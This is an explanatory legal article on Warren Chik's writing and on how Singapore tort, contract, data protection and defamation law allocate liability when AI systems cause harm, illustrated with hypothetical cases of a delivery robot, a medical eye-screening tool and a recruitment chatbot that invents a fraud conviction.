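# Warren Chik on civil liability for harm caused by AI and autonomous systems

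## Chik's writing on AI harm and the Singapore law behind it

Warren B. Chik is an associate professor of law at Singapore Management University (SMU) who writes on information technology, data protection and artificial intelligence (AI). Some of his work relates to civil liability for AI, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm. The possible defendants are usually the developer who builds the system, the deployer who puts it into service, and the user who operates or relies on it. Singapore has no general statute that decides which of them is liable, so liability depends mainly on contract and tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. Judges rather than Parliament have made most of Singapore's tort law.

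Before his academic career, Chik worked in the Attorney-General's Chambers, the government's legal office. He was a deputy public prosecutor from 1996 and a state counsel in the international affairs division from 1998 to 2003, according to his curriculum vitae on the Singapore Management University (SMU) website (2026). He joined SMU in 2005, was deputy director of its Centre for AI and Data Governance (now the Centre for Digital Law) from 2019 to 2024, and became director of the SMU Law Academy in 2026.

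Five of Chik's works are relevant. The closest to the subject is a book chapter, *Legal governance of artificial intelligence in healthcare devices and services in Singapore* (Chik and Sugumaran, 2024), which covers AI across the health sector, including medical devices, administrative support and tools for clinical decisions. *Generative artificial intelligence* (Chik, 2024) examines the threat that systems such as chatbots pose to personal data and to the accuracy of information about people. An earlier article, *The reasonableness standard of compliance in the Singapore Personal Data Protection Act* (Chik, 2022), explains the test for whether an organisation has complied with the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), partly by comparing that test with fair use in copyright law. His 2021 chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection in Singapore" discusses AI as both a means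 of protecting data and a risk to it. According to Singapore Management University's summary, *Using AI to manage personal data*, he wanted the next revision of the PDPA to give AI a larger place. The textbook *Information and communications technology law in Singapore* (Chik and Saw, 2020) is the broadest of the five and surveys online regulation, domain names, e-commerce, computer crime and data protection.

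None of these is a general theory of liability for autonomous systems. As of January 2026, no title on Chik's publication list was about tort claims over such systems. The closest in subject is a 2015 conference talk on drones. The textbook has since grown to 704 pages. Among the additions, Chik and Saw (2026), in *Information and communications technology law in Singapore (2nd edition)*, highlight laws on scams, on the misuse of personal information and cybersecurity tools, and on intellectual property. In *Law and Technology in Singapore (2nd Edition)* (Chesterman, Goh and Phang, 2025), which has some forty contributors, Chik wrote the chapter on the history of technology policy, and Kumaralingam Amirthalingam, Gary Chan and Hannah Yee-Fen Lim wrote the tort chapter.

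This reflects the nature of the field as well as Chik's own interests. Brownsword (2020), in a review of *Information and Communications Technology Law in Singapore*, called most of the field "regulatory through and through". Statutes such as the PDPA dominate it, and courts largely interpret them. Compensation for accidents, by contrast, falls under the law of negligence, which judges built case by case. A scholar of technology statutes deals with negligence mostly where a statute leaves a gap or where a regulator's guidance might help a court decide what counts as careful conduct. Anyone who wants Chik's view on who pays therefore has to read his work on particular statutes and sectors alongside tort law that other people have set out.

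### Negligence, element by element

Negligence is the tort of causing damage by failing to take the care that the law requires. The leading authority is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Spandeck Engineering (S) Pte Ltd v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007). A claimant must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and caused damage through that breach. The claimant must also prove and quantify the losses, which must not be too remote from the breach.

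In a hypothetical accident, a delivery robot swerves on a footpath and breaks a jogger's wrist. One company trained the navigation software. A second company bought the robot and runs the delivery service, and one of its employees was supposed to be watching the camera feed.

**Duty.** *Spandeck* set a single test for duty of care in every negligence claim, whether the loss is physical injury or purely financial. A building contractor with a S$31.78 million contract to redevelop an army medical camp complained that the agency supervising the project had certified its work at too low a value. The contractor had no contract with the agency, and it had already passed the project to another builder and lost its right to arbitrate, so it sued the agency in negligence.

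The test begins with factual foreseeability, which means the defendant ought to have known that its carelessness would harm the claimant. The court remarked that claimants almost always meet this requirement. The second requirement is proximity, a close enough relationship between the two sides. It can be physical (nearness in space and time), circumstantial (such as between a professional and a client) or causal (a direct link between the conduct and the injury). It also counts in the claimant's favour if the defendant voluntarily assumed responsibility and the claimant relied on that. If both requirements are met, the defendant owes a duty of care on the face of it, and the court then considers whether policy reasons should cancel that duty. The court's own example was a set of contracts that already defines the parties' rights and liabilities. In *Spandeck* the loss was foreseeable, but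 the contractor still failed because the agency owed it no duty.

The jogger should have little trouble showing proximity to the delivery company, whose robot was on the same footpath. The software developer's connection to her is less direct, but its product steered the robot. A firm that labelled street photographs for the training data is more remote still, and its proximity to her could seriously be disputed. The policy stage matters more in claims between the businesses. If the delivery company's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability, a court may well refuse to let the company avoid the cap by suing in tort. That objection has much less force against the jogger, who was not a party to the contract.

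The novelty of AI does not by itself rule out a duty of care. The court said that the lack of a factual precedent "should not preclude the court from extending liability" where this is just and fair, and the Singapore Court of Appeal again treated *Spandeck* as the single test in *NTUC Foodfare Co-operative Ltd v SIA Engineering Co Ltd and another* (2018). Duty is probably the easiest part of an AI claim to establish, at least for physical injuries.

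**Breach.** To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares the conduct of the people and companies behind the robot with the level of care the law requires, called the standard of care. The court may ask whether the developer tested the software on crowded footpaths, whether the delivery company ignored earlier near misses, and whether the employee was looking at the screen. If they all took reasonable care, the jogger's claim in negligence fails, even if the robot made a bad mistake.

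The jogger must also prove that the particular lapse caused her injury. If she proves that the developer skipped a round of tests, she must still show that those tests would probably have exposed the fault that made the robot swerve.

Under the remoteness rule, damage is recoverable only if its kind was foreseeable. The court in *Spandeck* distinguished this question from foreseeability at the duty stage. The rule helps claimants against AI companies because the kind of harm can be foreseeable even if nobody predicted the exact computation that led to it. For example, a collision injury is a foreseeable kind of harm from a badly steered robot, even if nobody predicted why it would swerve.

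### Other rules that can make someone pay

Negligence is only one way to shift a loss. Five other terms come up in any discussion of AI liability.

| Rule | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Makers and sellers answer for harm caused by a defective product; some countries require proof of fault and others do not | A kettle with bad wiring burns its owner, who claims against the manufacturer |
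| Strict liability | Liability that does not depend on proof of fault | A private keeper pays for a mauling by his tiger, however sound the cage |
| No-fault compensation | A scheme pays the victim once the victim shows harm from the accident, without proof of fault or defect | A worker slips on a factory floor and collects from work injury insurance |
| Vicarious liability | One party answers for another's tort, typically an employer for an employee | A courier firm pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery |
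| Non-delegable duty | The holder of the duty stays liable even after engaging a contractor to perform it | A school answers for the carelessness of a swimming instructor it hired from outside |

People often confuse strict product liability, no-fault compensation and vicarious liability. Under strict product liability, the claimant need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she must still prove that the product was defective, which can be nearly as hard with software. No-fault compensation removes both requirements. Vicarious liability and non-delegable duties usually still require someone to have been at fault, but they make more people liable for that fault. *Medical AI, standard of care in negligence and tort law* (Chan, 2021) examines vicarious liability and non-delegable duties, and appears in the same volume as Chik's 2021 chapter on data protection.

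### Why AI strains these rules

Different parties collect the data for an AI system, train the model, choose it for a task and monitor it in use. In the Singapore chapter of Chambers' practice guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the law firm Drew & Napier points out that a claimant may struggle to identify the party at fault, and that any party she sues can blame another earlier or later in the chain. In its 2024 framework for generative AI, the government suggests dividing liability according to how much control each party had. This is a sensible starting point, but the framework is voluntary, and the claimant may not know who controlled what.

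Opacity makes both breach and causation even harder to prove. If nobody can explain why the robot swerved, it is hard to show that the cause was a defect in the code rather than, say, a dirty camera. Human supervision may not help the claimant either. As Chambers notes, a person checking a system that is meant to outperform people may be unable to spot an error in time to prevent it, and it then seems harsh to call that person careless.

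An AI system's behaviour can also change after the sale, as it learns from new data or the developer updates it. A kettle stays roughly the same after it leaves the factory, so a court can examine its design and production line. The robot's developer can reply that the delivery company's data or settings had altered the software by the time the robot hit the jogger. A defendant might go further and argue that the machine's autonomy breaks the chain of causation. Chambers expects Singapore courts to reject this argument on grounds of public policy. That seems right, because otherwise a victim's claim would be weaker the more autonomous the system was.

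Finally, the system itself cannot be sued, since it is not a legal person, and it has no money. This creates a gap in vicarious liability in particular, which requires somebody to have committed a tort. The delivery company is liable for the employee who looked away from the screen. But if the employee was attentive and only the software failed, then on ordinary principles there is no tort for which the company is vicariously liable, and the jogger has to show fault by the company itself or by the developer.

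Singapore's highest court has faced a version of this problem in contract law. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Chambers recounts, programs belonging to Quoine and B2C2 traded on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. B2C2's program used a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for 1 Ethereum when market data ran short. Quoine forgot to update several critical systems, the data ran short, and trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts rested on a mistake, so the court had to decide whether B2C2 had known of it. The court examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer from the time of the programming until the contracts were formed. It found that the programmer had not known of the mistake and upheld the trades.

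In *Quoine*, the court looked to the knowledge of the human behind the program. This worked well because the program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and because one of B2C2's founders had written almost all of it. Chambers leaves open whether the approach would work for a non-deterministic system or one with many programmers. Most modern AI systems have many programmers and often produce outputs that are hard to predict. *Quoine* also concerned knowledge in contract, so it can guide a negligence court only by analogy.

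### The position in 2026

As of May 2026, according to Chambers, Singapore had not added any special rules on liability for AI to its laws, and no case had reached its courts over damages from an AI system that failed to perform as expected. Existing tort and contract law applies, including to AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore has no product liability law of the British or European type. It also has not adopted a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, which would have eased the claimant's burden. The European Union proposed such a presumption but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The discussion of the jogger above is therefore a forecast from general principles.

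A business that buys an AI system can negotiate a contract that guarantees a level of accuracy or provides an indemnity if things go wrong, though how much it gets depends on its bargaining power. The Sale of Goods Act 1979 and the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 offer buyers some further protection. These protections are of little use to a bystander, who has no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

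Parliament has legislated for particular uses of AI. The Health Products Act 2007 requires medical devices that use machine learning to be registered, and a 2025 statute created a tort covering certain harmful fake material, including material made with generative AI. The rules for autonomous vehicle trials come closest to dealing with compensation in advance. Whoever runs a trial must carry liability insurance or put up security instead, and must fit a data recorder, which should make crashes easier to investigate. Elsewhere the government relies on voluntary guidelines. Truby (2026), in a review of *Law and Technology in Singapore*, calls this mixture of guidance and small statutory changes the "Singapore way" and reports that several chapters treat the allocation of liability as unresolved. In the same month that Chambers updated its guide, the Ministry of Transport began consulting on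 a fuller legal framework for autonomous vehicles, including compensation and insurance.

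## Who is liable when medical AI injures a patient

Healthcare is probably the subject in Chik's work where an AI error is most likely to injure someone. In the abstract of their 2024 chapter, Chik and Sugumaran list the main benefits of medical AI: it can do things no person could do by hand, make detection and diagnosis more accurate, and keep staff out of situations where an infection might spread, and it may lower costs in the long term. Some of the tools they discuss support clinical decisions "with or without human oversight". Oversight matters to liability because a person whose job was to check the output may also have been careless. Chik and Sugumaran don't say in the abstract who should pay when a patient is injured, and they don't propose any reform there. The sources on those questions are the courts, Parliament and other scholars, chiefly Gary Chan, a law professor at SMU.

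As an example of the government's approach, Chik and Sugumaran cite an agreement between SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics, and SGInnovate, a state-owned investor in technology companies. *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health*, given at the signing ceremony, describes tools that local teams had already built. One estimates from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to develop severe pneumonia. Another, the Singapore Eye Lesion Analyser Plus (SELENA+), came from the Singapore National Eye Centre, the Singapore Eye Research Institute and the computing school of the National University of Singapore. The developer of a medical AI system in Singapore may therefore be a public institution rather than a software company.

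The Health Sciences Authority regulates medical devices, including software. Its April 2022 guidelines require developers to provide the software's intended purpose, details of its input data and its performance specifications, according to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. These documents could matter in a later lawsuit because they record what the developer said the product was for.

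However, certain licensed healthcare providers that build AI software for their own patients are exempt from registering it, according to Rajah & Tann's *HSA consults on exempting an AI software as a medical device*, and in mid-2025 HSA consulted on a wider exemption. It has since introduced one for systems that public healthcare bodies develop for use in public healthcare, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *HSA introduces exemption from manufacturer’s licensing and product registration requirements for AI-SaMD* reports. A patient injured by an exempt system can still sue for negligence, but she may have fewer outside records to use as evidence, and the developer and the hospital may be the same defendant.

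### How Singapore courts judge doctors

A judge needs to hear from other doctors to decide whether a doctor was careless. For diagnosis and treatment, Singapore courts apply the Bolam-Bolitho test, named after two English cases. Under *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, even if other doctors would have done something else. *Bolitho* adds that this opinion must be logically defensible, so a doctor cannot escape liability just because colleagues follow the same unsound practice. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, note that the court judges the doctor by what was known at the time.

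The standard also depends on the doctor's working conditions. Kennedys' *A healthcare professional's duty to advise* recounts *Noor Azlin* (2019), a case about a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer. The Court of Appeal said that emergency doctors, who see many patients under pressure, may concentrate on the symptoms in front of them and on ruling out anything life-threatening. It expected more thorough follow-up from the respiratory specialist, who was the last doctor in line to catch the problem.

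The law on medical advice has changed twice in recent years. Until 2017 the courts applied Bolam-Bolitho to advice too. Then, in *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* (2017), the Court of Appeal adopted a test that gave more weight to what the patient would want to know. Some doctors reacted by practising defensively. A disciplinary tribunal added to the problem in 2018 by fining a doctor, Lim Lian Arn, $100,000 for failing to explain the risks of a fairly routine steroid injection. A higher court overturned that decision the following year and said that doctors need not mention "every conceivable risk". A Ministry of Health workgroup reported in November 2019 that many in the profession were unsure what informed consent required.

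Parliament responded with section 37 of the Civil Law Act 1909, in force since 1 July 2022, which is a compromise between the two earlier tests. The doctor must again act in a way that a respectable body of medical opinion accepts, and that opinion must be logical. But the doctor's peers can no longer decide for themselves what information is relevant. They must consider whether the doctor gave the patient the information that a person in the same circumstances would reasonably require to make an informed decision, along with anything the doctor knew, or ought to have known, was material to this patient. Material information includes anything relevant to a concern that the patient raised or that the medical records should have made apparent. The doctor must have a reasonable justification for leaving out anything material.

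Section 37 leaves open whether doctors must tell patients that software read their scans. Kennedys describes a 2025 High Court case over a difficult childbirth, *Cheng Shi Ying Cherissa v Khoo Chong Kiat*, in which the judge thought it impractical to require explicit consent for each act within a procedure. A court might likewise treat a software reading as one routine step in an eye examination. That argument would be much weaker if the patient had asked who or what would examine the images. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite some ethicists who think doctors may have an ethical duty to tell patients about AI and others who think compulsory disclosure could do more harm than good.

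In an interview for SMU City Perspectives' *Untangling the legal web* (2023), Chan said the law of negligence would probably not require doctors to understand or explain how an AI model works in detail. He thought the important question is whether the doctor knows how reliable the system is for the intended use. He also warned against "information dumping", or overwhelming patients with details that are irrelevant to them.

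### An illustration: the eye scan that missed a disease

In a hypothetical case, a man with diabetes goes to a hospital clinic for his yearly eye check. A nurse photographs the back of each eye, and a screening system that the hospital bought from an outside developer finds no disease. The doctor, a hospital employee, accepts the result without opening the photographs and tells the man to come back in a year. Seven months later he loses most of the sight in one eye. A specialist who looks at the old photograph sees signs of disease that the system missed.

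The man's most conventional claim is against the doctor. She clearly owed him a duty of care, so the argument would be about breach, specifically whether a responsible body of doctors would have relied on the result without looking at the photographs. In the 2023 interview, Chan said it was unclear whether a doctor who accepts a wrong AI recommendation is negligent, and that one would probably need to know more about the doctor's basis for accepting it. If the hospital had tested the system on its own patients and found that it missed no more cases than human readers did, the doctor had a good basis. But if the man had complained of blurred vision that morning, or the system had marked the image as poor, the fact that colleagues rely on the software for routine checks would give her little protection, because relying on it despite a warning sign is hard to defend logically.

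The doctor's role also matters. A general practitioner working through a long list of screening patients is in a somewhat similar position to the emergency doctor in *Noor Azlin*. An eye specialist who saw the man on referral would be the last doctor to assess him, so a court would probably expect her to look at the photograph herself.

Even if the doctor was careless, the claim could fail on causation. The man must prove that a referral seven months earlier would probably have saved his sight. If he argues instead that she should have told him about the software, he must show that he would have acted differently, such as by asking for a human reading, and that the human reader would have spotted the disease.

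He could also sue the hospital, which probably has more money and better insurance. Because the doctor is its employee, the hospital is vicariously liable if she was negligent, but not if she acted reasonably. Chan pointed out in the interview that the hospital is liable for her negligence even if it chose the system with proper diligence.

The man would then have to show that the hospital itself was at fault. It may have bought the system without reading the developer's test results, failed to train its staff, or never compared the system's results with later diagnoses. Chan recommends diligence before adoption, training where possible, and regular reviews afterwards. A hospital with records of all this would be hard to sue successfully. If it kept no records, a court might draw inferences against it, particularly on matters that only the hospital could have documented.

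Another argument is that a hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, so it remains responsible even when it uses an outside supplier. In his 2021 chapter, Chan argued that neither this doctrine nor vicarious liability is by itself a basis for holding hospitals and doctors strictly liable for injuries from medical AI. This seems right in principle, since both doctrines normally still require someone to have been careless.

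English law may be slightly more developed on this point. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms in 2026. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes from it that the non-delegable duty of National Health Service trusts will extend to their use of AI, and that *Bolam* still applies. Neither conclusion contradicts Chan. If a Singapore court took the same approach, the man might be able to recover from the hospital for the developer's carelessness, though he would still get nothing if the developer had been careful. Recovering from the hospital would spare him from pursuing a company that may be abroad or insolvent.

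The claim against the developer is the hardest to predict. According to Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues, Chan thinks a developer can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable steps to modify its algorithm to prevent harms that it anticipated. So if the developer's own tests had shown that the system often missed disease in photographs from older cameras, and the developer neither fixed the problem nor told its customers, the man would have a good case. It also matters whether the developer knew, or ought to have known, where its product would be used. A developer that sold the system as a second opinion for specialists could object that the hospital had used it in place of a specialist's opinion.

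According to Chan, a developer may escape liability if the system's learning was unpredictable, because the risk was then not foreseeable. This defence seems limited, at least for a screening tool, because the kind of harm is foreseeable even if the particular error is not, as with the delivery robot. A developer that lets its system keep learning after the sale can also foresee that it might get worse, so a court could reasonably ask why nobody was checking it.

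A better defence for the developer is that every screening method misses some cases. Suppose the system catches 95 of every 100 diseased eyes and human readers catch 90. Suppose also that the developer published the system's figure, the hospital confirmed it on local patients, and the doctor knew it. The system still misses five, and the man's eye may be one of them. Nobody was careless, so nobody has to pay him, although the hospital's patients as a group are better off than before.

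Chan's main argument in the 2021 chapter is that the standard of care in negligence is flexible enough for medical AI, because a court can weigh efficiency, innovation, ethical guidelines and patient welfare against one another. He is probably right that judges can decide these cases without a new theory of fault. A flexible standard helps a court identify carelessness, but it does not help the eye patient if nobody was careless. Whether the patient should be compensated anyway is a question about strict liability or no-fault compensation.

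### When the doctor overrules the system

Now suppose the system had flagged the disease and the doctor, after a quick look at the photograph, had dismissed the warning. Bolam-Bolitho again applies, and the answer depends on what her peers would have done. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues expect that doctors will be obliged to dismiss an AI recommendation in some situations, and could be liable if they don't, while in others they may safely disregard it. They also warn that requiring doctors to document every disagreement with the system may push them towards agreeing with it, since agreement requires no explanation.

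Under American malpractice law, a doctor who uses AI to help choose between a standard drug and a non-standard one is likely to be liable only if she prescribes the non-standard drug and it injures the patient, whether or not the software recommended it. This covers two of eight possible scenarios, since the software can recommend either drug, its recommendation can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or reject it. A cautious doctor therefore has reason to use AI only to confirm what she already planned to do, and to ignore unusual recommendations even when they are better. This could change as doctors come to accept the use of AI as part of standard care.

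The incentives in Singapore are similar, because *Bolam* also protects accepted practice. But under *Bolitho*, a Singapore judge can reject a practice that has become hard to justify. If a screening system had plainly outperformed human readers over several years and many thousands of patients, the support of like-minded colleagues might no longer protect a doctor who ignored its warnings out of habit. The eye case also differs from the American drug example, which assumes that standard care exists independently of the software. In a screening clinic, the software's reading may be the standard care.

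Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor has a duty to adopt or rely on AI only where an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough meaningful information about it to make a judgment suited to the patient. She distinguishes transparency before a system goes into use from the ability to interpret its results afterwards. Under this approach, the doctor who dismissed the warning would be in a much weaker position if the hospital had validated the system and told her how it performed than if a salesman had left it for a trial.

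AI may also complicate a test that relies on peer opinion by changing how the peers practise. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues mention a study in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, were continuously exposed to AI assistance and then found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. One public hospital group in Singapore, the National University Health System, has introduced "AI-free periods", although the head of its AI office doubts that a loss of skill is inevitable. If most doctors stop reading eye photographs themselves, not reading them becomes accepted practice, and *Bolam* will give more protection than it does today to a doctor who relies on the software. The logic requirement would be the main check on this.

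### Guidelines as evidence of proper care

While medical opinion on AI is still forming, official guidance may fill part of the gap. The main document is Singapore's Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines (AIHGle). According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence and life sciences*, the Ministry of Health, HSA and Integrated Health Information Systems, then the public health sector's technology agency, published it in October 2021. An updated version followed in March 2026. The 2021 guidelines advise developers on designing, building and testing a system, and list steps and precautions for implementers, such as hospitals, to take before using one.

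AIHGle is not binding, so a breach of it is not automatically negligence, and a hospital that followed every step could still have been careless in some other way. But a judge deciding what a reasonable hospital does before it starts using an eye-screening system would find a list of steps useful, and a hospital that had skipped them would need to explain why. Chan (2026), in *AI in healthcare*, examines how such guidelines can inform the standard of care for hospitals and doctors, including when they rely on AI, what they tell patients about it, and how they deal with systems that nobody can fully explain. Clyde & Co reports that the taskforce expects courts in England to require expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done in the specific task. In Singapore, too, guidelines would probably supplement expert evidence rather than replace it.

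The guidance has gaps where the eye patient would need it. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues reviewed nine Singapore documents, four on AI and medical software and five professional codes. They credit AIHGle with encouraging hospitals to understand how well a task was done before AI was introduced, but found no guidance in the edition they reviewed on when full automation is appropriate. None of the professional codes explicitly covered the ethical use of AI. They also noted that HSA's public register of medical devices had no dedicated list of AI products. Without one, it is harder for doctors or a patient's lawyer to see which tools have approval.

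Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues want the government to clarify how liability is divided among health professionals, implementers and developers. They advise against a single formula and would vary the division according to how much human oversight a tool needs, the responsibilities of the people involved and the harm the tool could do. They also take up Chan's point that the standard of care for medical AI is a "moving target", and suggest that regulators say more about how developers should validate their systems and how far doctors may rely on them. More detailed guidance would make it easier for the eye patient to prove that someone had been careless, but it would also give a hospital that had followed it a stronger defence against him.

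## Liability for misused personal data and false statements by AI

A language model can harm people by revealing their private information or inventing facts about them. Chik's 2024 article on generative AI covers both dangers and explains how the technology causes them. Such models learn from huge amounts of text, some of it about real people, and produce plausible sentences that may be false. The article's subtitle refers to the results as "false narratives about the person". Singapore Management University also lists a 2017 piece he wrote for the Singapore Law Gazette on fake news and the law's role in keeping data accurate.

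Chik examines existing and expected law and suggests both legal and non-legal measures. The abstract doesn't say what they are, or whether he would make the developer, the deployer or the user pay. He gave some idea of his priorities in an earlier podcast, *Artificial Intelligence & data protection in Singapore*, where he said that the public must understand whether an AI system is being used and what for. The accompanying summary adds that AI must not run unsupervised in certain situations. Transparency and supervision may prevent harm, but when these fail, a victim still needs a legal claim. The main options are the PDPA, defamation and negligence.

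### What a reasonable organisation would do

Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) balances people's right to protect their data against organisations' need to use it for purposes that "a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances". In his 2022 article, Chik calls this reasonableness test "open-ended" and argues that it is flexible enough to maintain the balance as the uses of data change. To explain what the test requires, he examines how it applies to different duties, situations and kinds of data, particularly the duties on consent and purpose.

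The test resembles the standard of care in negligence, since both depend on what is reasonable in the circumstances and neither makes an organisation liable without fault. In *Reed, Michael v Bellingham, Alex* (2022), the Singapore Court of Appeal confirmed that an employer's liability under the PDPA is fault-based, and refused to read vicarious liability into the Act. The PDPA normally exempts employees acting in the course of their employment and holds the employer responsible instead. But the court said that a rogue employee who takes pains to evade an organisation's proper data policies is acting outside that employment. So if an employee secretly pastes customer records into a chatbot despite a well-enforced ban, the employee may be liable instead of the company.

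Chik compares the test with fair use, the copyright doctrine that lets people use a protected work without permission if the use is fair. The comparison suggests how the test differs from negligence, which is mostly about how carefully someone acted. Under the PDPA, it also matters whether the organisation should have been using the data for that purpose at all. A company could train a model on its customers' health records with excellent security and still break the law. A claimant under the PDPA also doesn't have to establish a duty of care, because the statute itself imposes the duties.

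Chik also considers why the reasonableness test should stay separate from the definition of personal data. This matters for false statements, because the Act defines personal data as data about an identifiable individual, "whether true or not". An invented criminal conviction is therefore still personal data, regardless of whether the organisation behaved reasonably.

### Suing under the PDPA

Under section 48O of the PDPA, anyone who suffers loss or damage directly because of certain breaches can sue. These include breaches of Parts 4, 5 and 6, which contain the duties on consent, correction, accuracy and security, according to LawPlayer's copy of the section. The court can award damages, grant an injunction or give other relief. A victim can sue without first complaining to the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). But if the PDPC has already made a decision on the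 breach, the victim must wait until that decision is final.

*Reed* settled what kind of loss counts under an earlier version of the section. Michael Reed had invested in a fund that owned student property in Edinburgh. Alex Bellingham, who used to work for the group that managed the fund, joined a competitor and emailed Reed in 2018 to offer other investments. Reed asked how Bellingham knew about his investment and how he would protect the information. Bellingham promised not to contact him again, but wouldn't undertake not to misuse the data. The High Court found that Bellingham had breached the PDPA but dismissed Reed's claim because it thought neither emotional distress nor loss of control over personal data was "loss or damage".

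The Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed with the High Court about distress, and held that it does count as loss or damage. Because Parliament had created this right to sue, the court looked to the purpose of the Act rather than to the kinds of harm that tort law usually recognises. It reasoned that distress would often be the only harm from a data breach, so a right that excluded it would be of little practical use. The court agreed with the High Court that loss of control does not count, because every breach involves some loss of control and counting it would make the requirement of loss or damage meaningless.

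The court also required that the breach cause the distress directly, and held that trivial annoyance isn't enough. The claimant must personally have been distressed, although a judge may treat a reasonable person's likely reaction as evidence of this. Other relevant factors include the sensitivity of the data, the defendant's conduct and the risk of further breaches. Reed's emails were calm, but Bellingham's unreasonable refusal to give the undertaking decided the matter in Reed's favour. Reed wanted an injunction, so the case gives little guidance on how much money a distressed claimant should get.

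A later case suggests that the causation requirement limits claims in practice. In August 2025 the High Court ruled that the Singapore Kindness Movement had breached the PDPA by revealing a complainant's identity to the person he had complained about. According to Baker McKenzie, the court said that judges must strictly require a causal link between breach and distress.

These rules make it hard for people to claim compensation merely because a company trained a model on their data. In July 2026 the PDPC issued guidelines on generative AI, which are advisory but interpret binding duties. Under the guidelines, a general notice that mentions "new product development" is not enough to obtain consent for large-scale training (Baker McKenzie, 2026). *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (Chng, 2026) reports the PDPC's concerns that models could expose health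 records or credit information, and that data may be difficult to remove or correct once it is in a model.

A customer whose messages went into a model without her consent could therefore prove a breach, but under *Reed* she couldn't recover for loss of control alone. In *Reed*, the Court of Appeal drew on *Lloyd v Google* (2021), where the UK Supreme Court rejected a loss-of-control claim over Google's secret tracking of millions of iPhone users. The customer would have a much better case if the model had repeated her medical history to a stranger and this had seriously upset her. But if a million customers were affected, each would have to prove their own distress, so the regulator will probably have to deal with most unlawful training.

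Developers can train AI on some personal data without consent, because the PDPA has an exception for publicly available data. DSCI's *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026) summarises the PDPC's June 2026 draft, under which data behind a paywall or registration page could still count as publicly available. The developer's use of the data would also have to be reasonable.

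Chik has also written about federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one model without pooling their data. Three hospitals, for example, could each train a copy on their own patients' records and send only the resulting changes to a coordinator, who would combine them. In *Can federated learning solve AI's data privacy problem?*, Chik and Gamper (2024) analyse the method under the European Union's data protection law and argue that it can help organisations comply. They doubt that it will spread widely enough to make much more data available without support from policymakers and regulators. A book chapter that Chik co-wrote, *Ethical considerations and legal issues relating to federated learning* (2024), also covers fairness, ownership of the system and its output, and governance.

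Neither abstract specifies who should pay if the shared model leaks a patient's details. Under the PDPA, each private hospital would presumably remain responsible for how it used its own records. The patient might struggle to prove which hospital was at fault, particularly if several had treated her and no one could tell from the model whose records the details came from.

### An illustration: the chatbot that invented a conviction

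In a hypothetical case, a recruitment agency offers employers a chatbot that answers questions about job candidates. The chatbot uses a language model from an outside developer, and the developer processes the questions for the agency under a written contract. A manager at a company asks about one candidate, and the chatbot replies that she has a conviction for fraud. She has no criminal record. The manager forwards the answer to a colleague, and the company rejects the candidate. The agency is the deployer and the company is the user.

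Section 23 of the PDPA requires an organisation to make a reasonable effort to ensure that the personal data it collects is accurate and complete. The duty applies if the organisation is likely to use the data for a decision that affects the person, or to disclose it to another organisation. A claim under this section is probably easiest to make against the company that rejected the candidate. It used the chatbot's answer to make a decision about her, apparently without asking her or checking any other source.

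The agency disclosed the false statement to another organisation, but it could argue that it never collected any data about a conviction because the model made it up. This is a serious difficulty in applying section 23 to generative AI. The argument would be much weaker if the chatbot had relied on a file in the agency's database that recorded someone else's details as the candidate's. The agency would then have collected inaccurate data, and its liability under section 23 would depend on whether it had made a reasonable effort to check the data.

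The developer has a stronger defence. Under the PDPA, an organisation that processes data on another's behalf is a data intermediary. If it has a written contract, it is exempt from most duties, including accuracy, but must still protect the data. The exemption wouldn't cover data that the developer collected to train its own model. According to DSCI, the PDPC's draft likewise gave deployers primary responsibility for ensuring that the systems they choose can meet PDPA obligations. The Act would have imposed no data protection duties on the user if they had been a private individual asking out of curiosity at home.

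The candidate could also ask for a correction. This may be fairly easy if the error is in a database that the chatbot consults, but hard if it is in the trained model. DSCI notes that the draft encouraged organisations to remove inaccurate data before future training runs and to adopt techniques for making models "unlearn" information as those techniques mature. Until then, the chatbot might keep repeating the accusation.

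**Defamation.** The candidate must show that the statement would damage her reputation, that it identified her and that someone else received it. A false claim that she committed fraud clearly qualifies. She wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and a defendant who argued that the statement was true would have to prove it. This makes defamation attractive to victims of AI errors, because they don't need to find out why the model made the error.

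The manager published the statement by forwarding it. Flascher (2023) explains in *AI hallucinations* that repeating a false and defamatory statement is a new publication under English law, even if a chatbot produced it first. A Singapore court would probably take the same view. The manager might have a defence of qualified privilege, which can protect an honest message between people with a shared interest in the subject, such as two colleagues deciding whom to hire.

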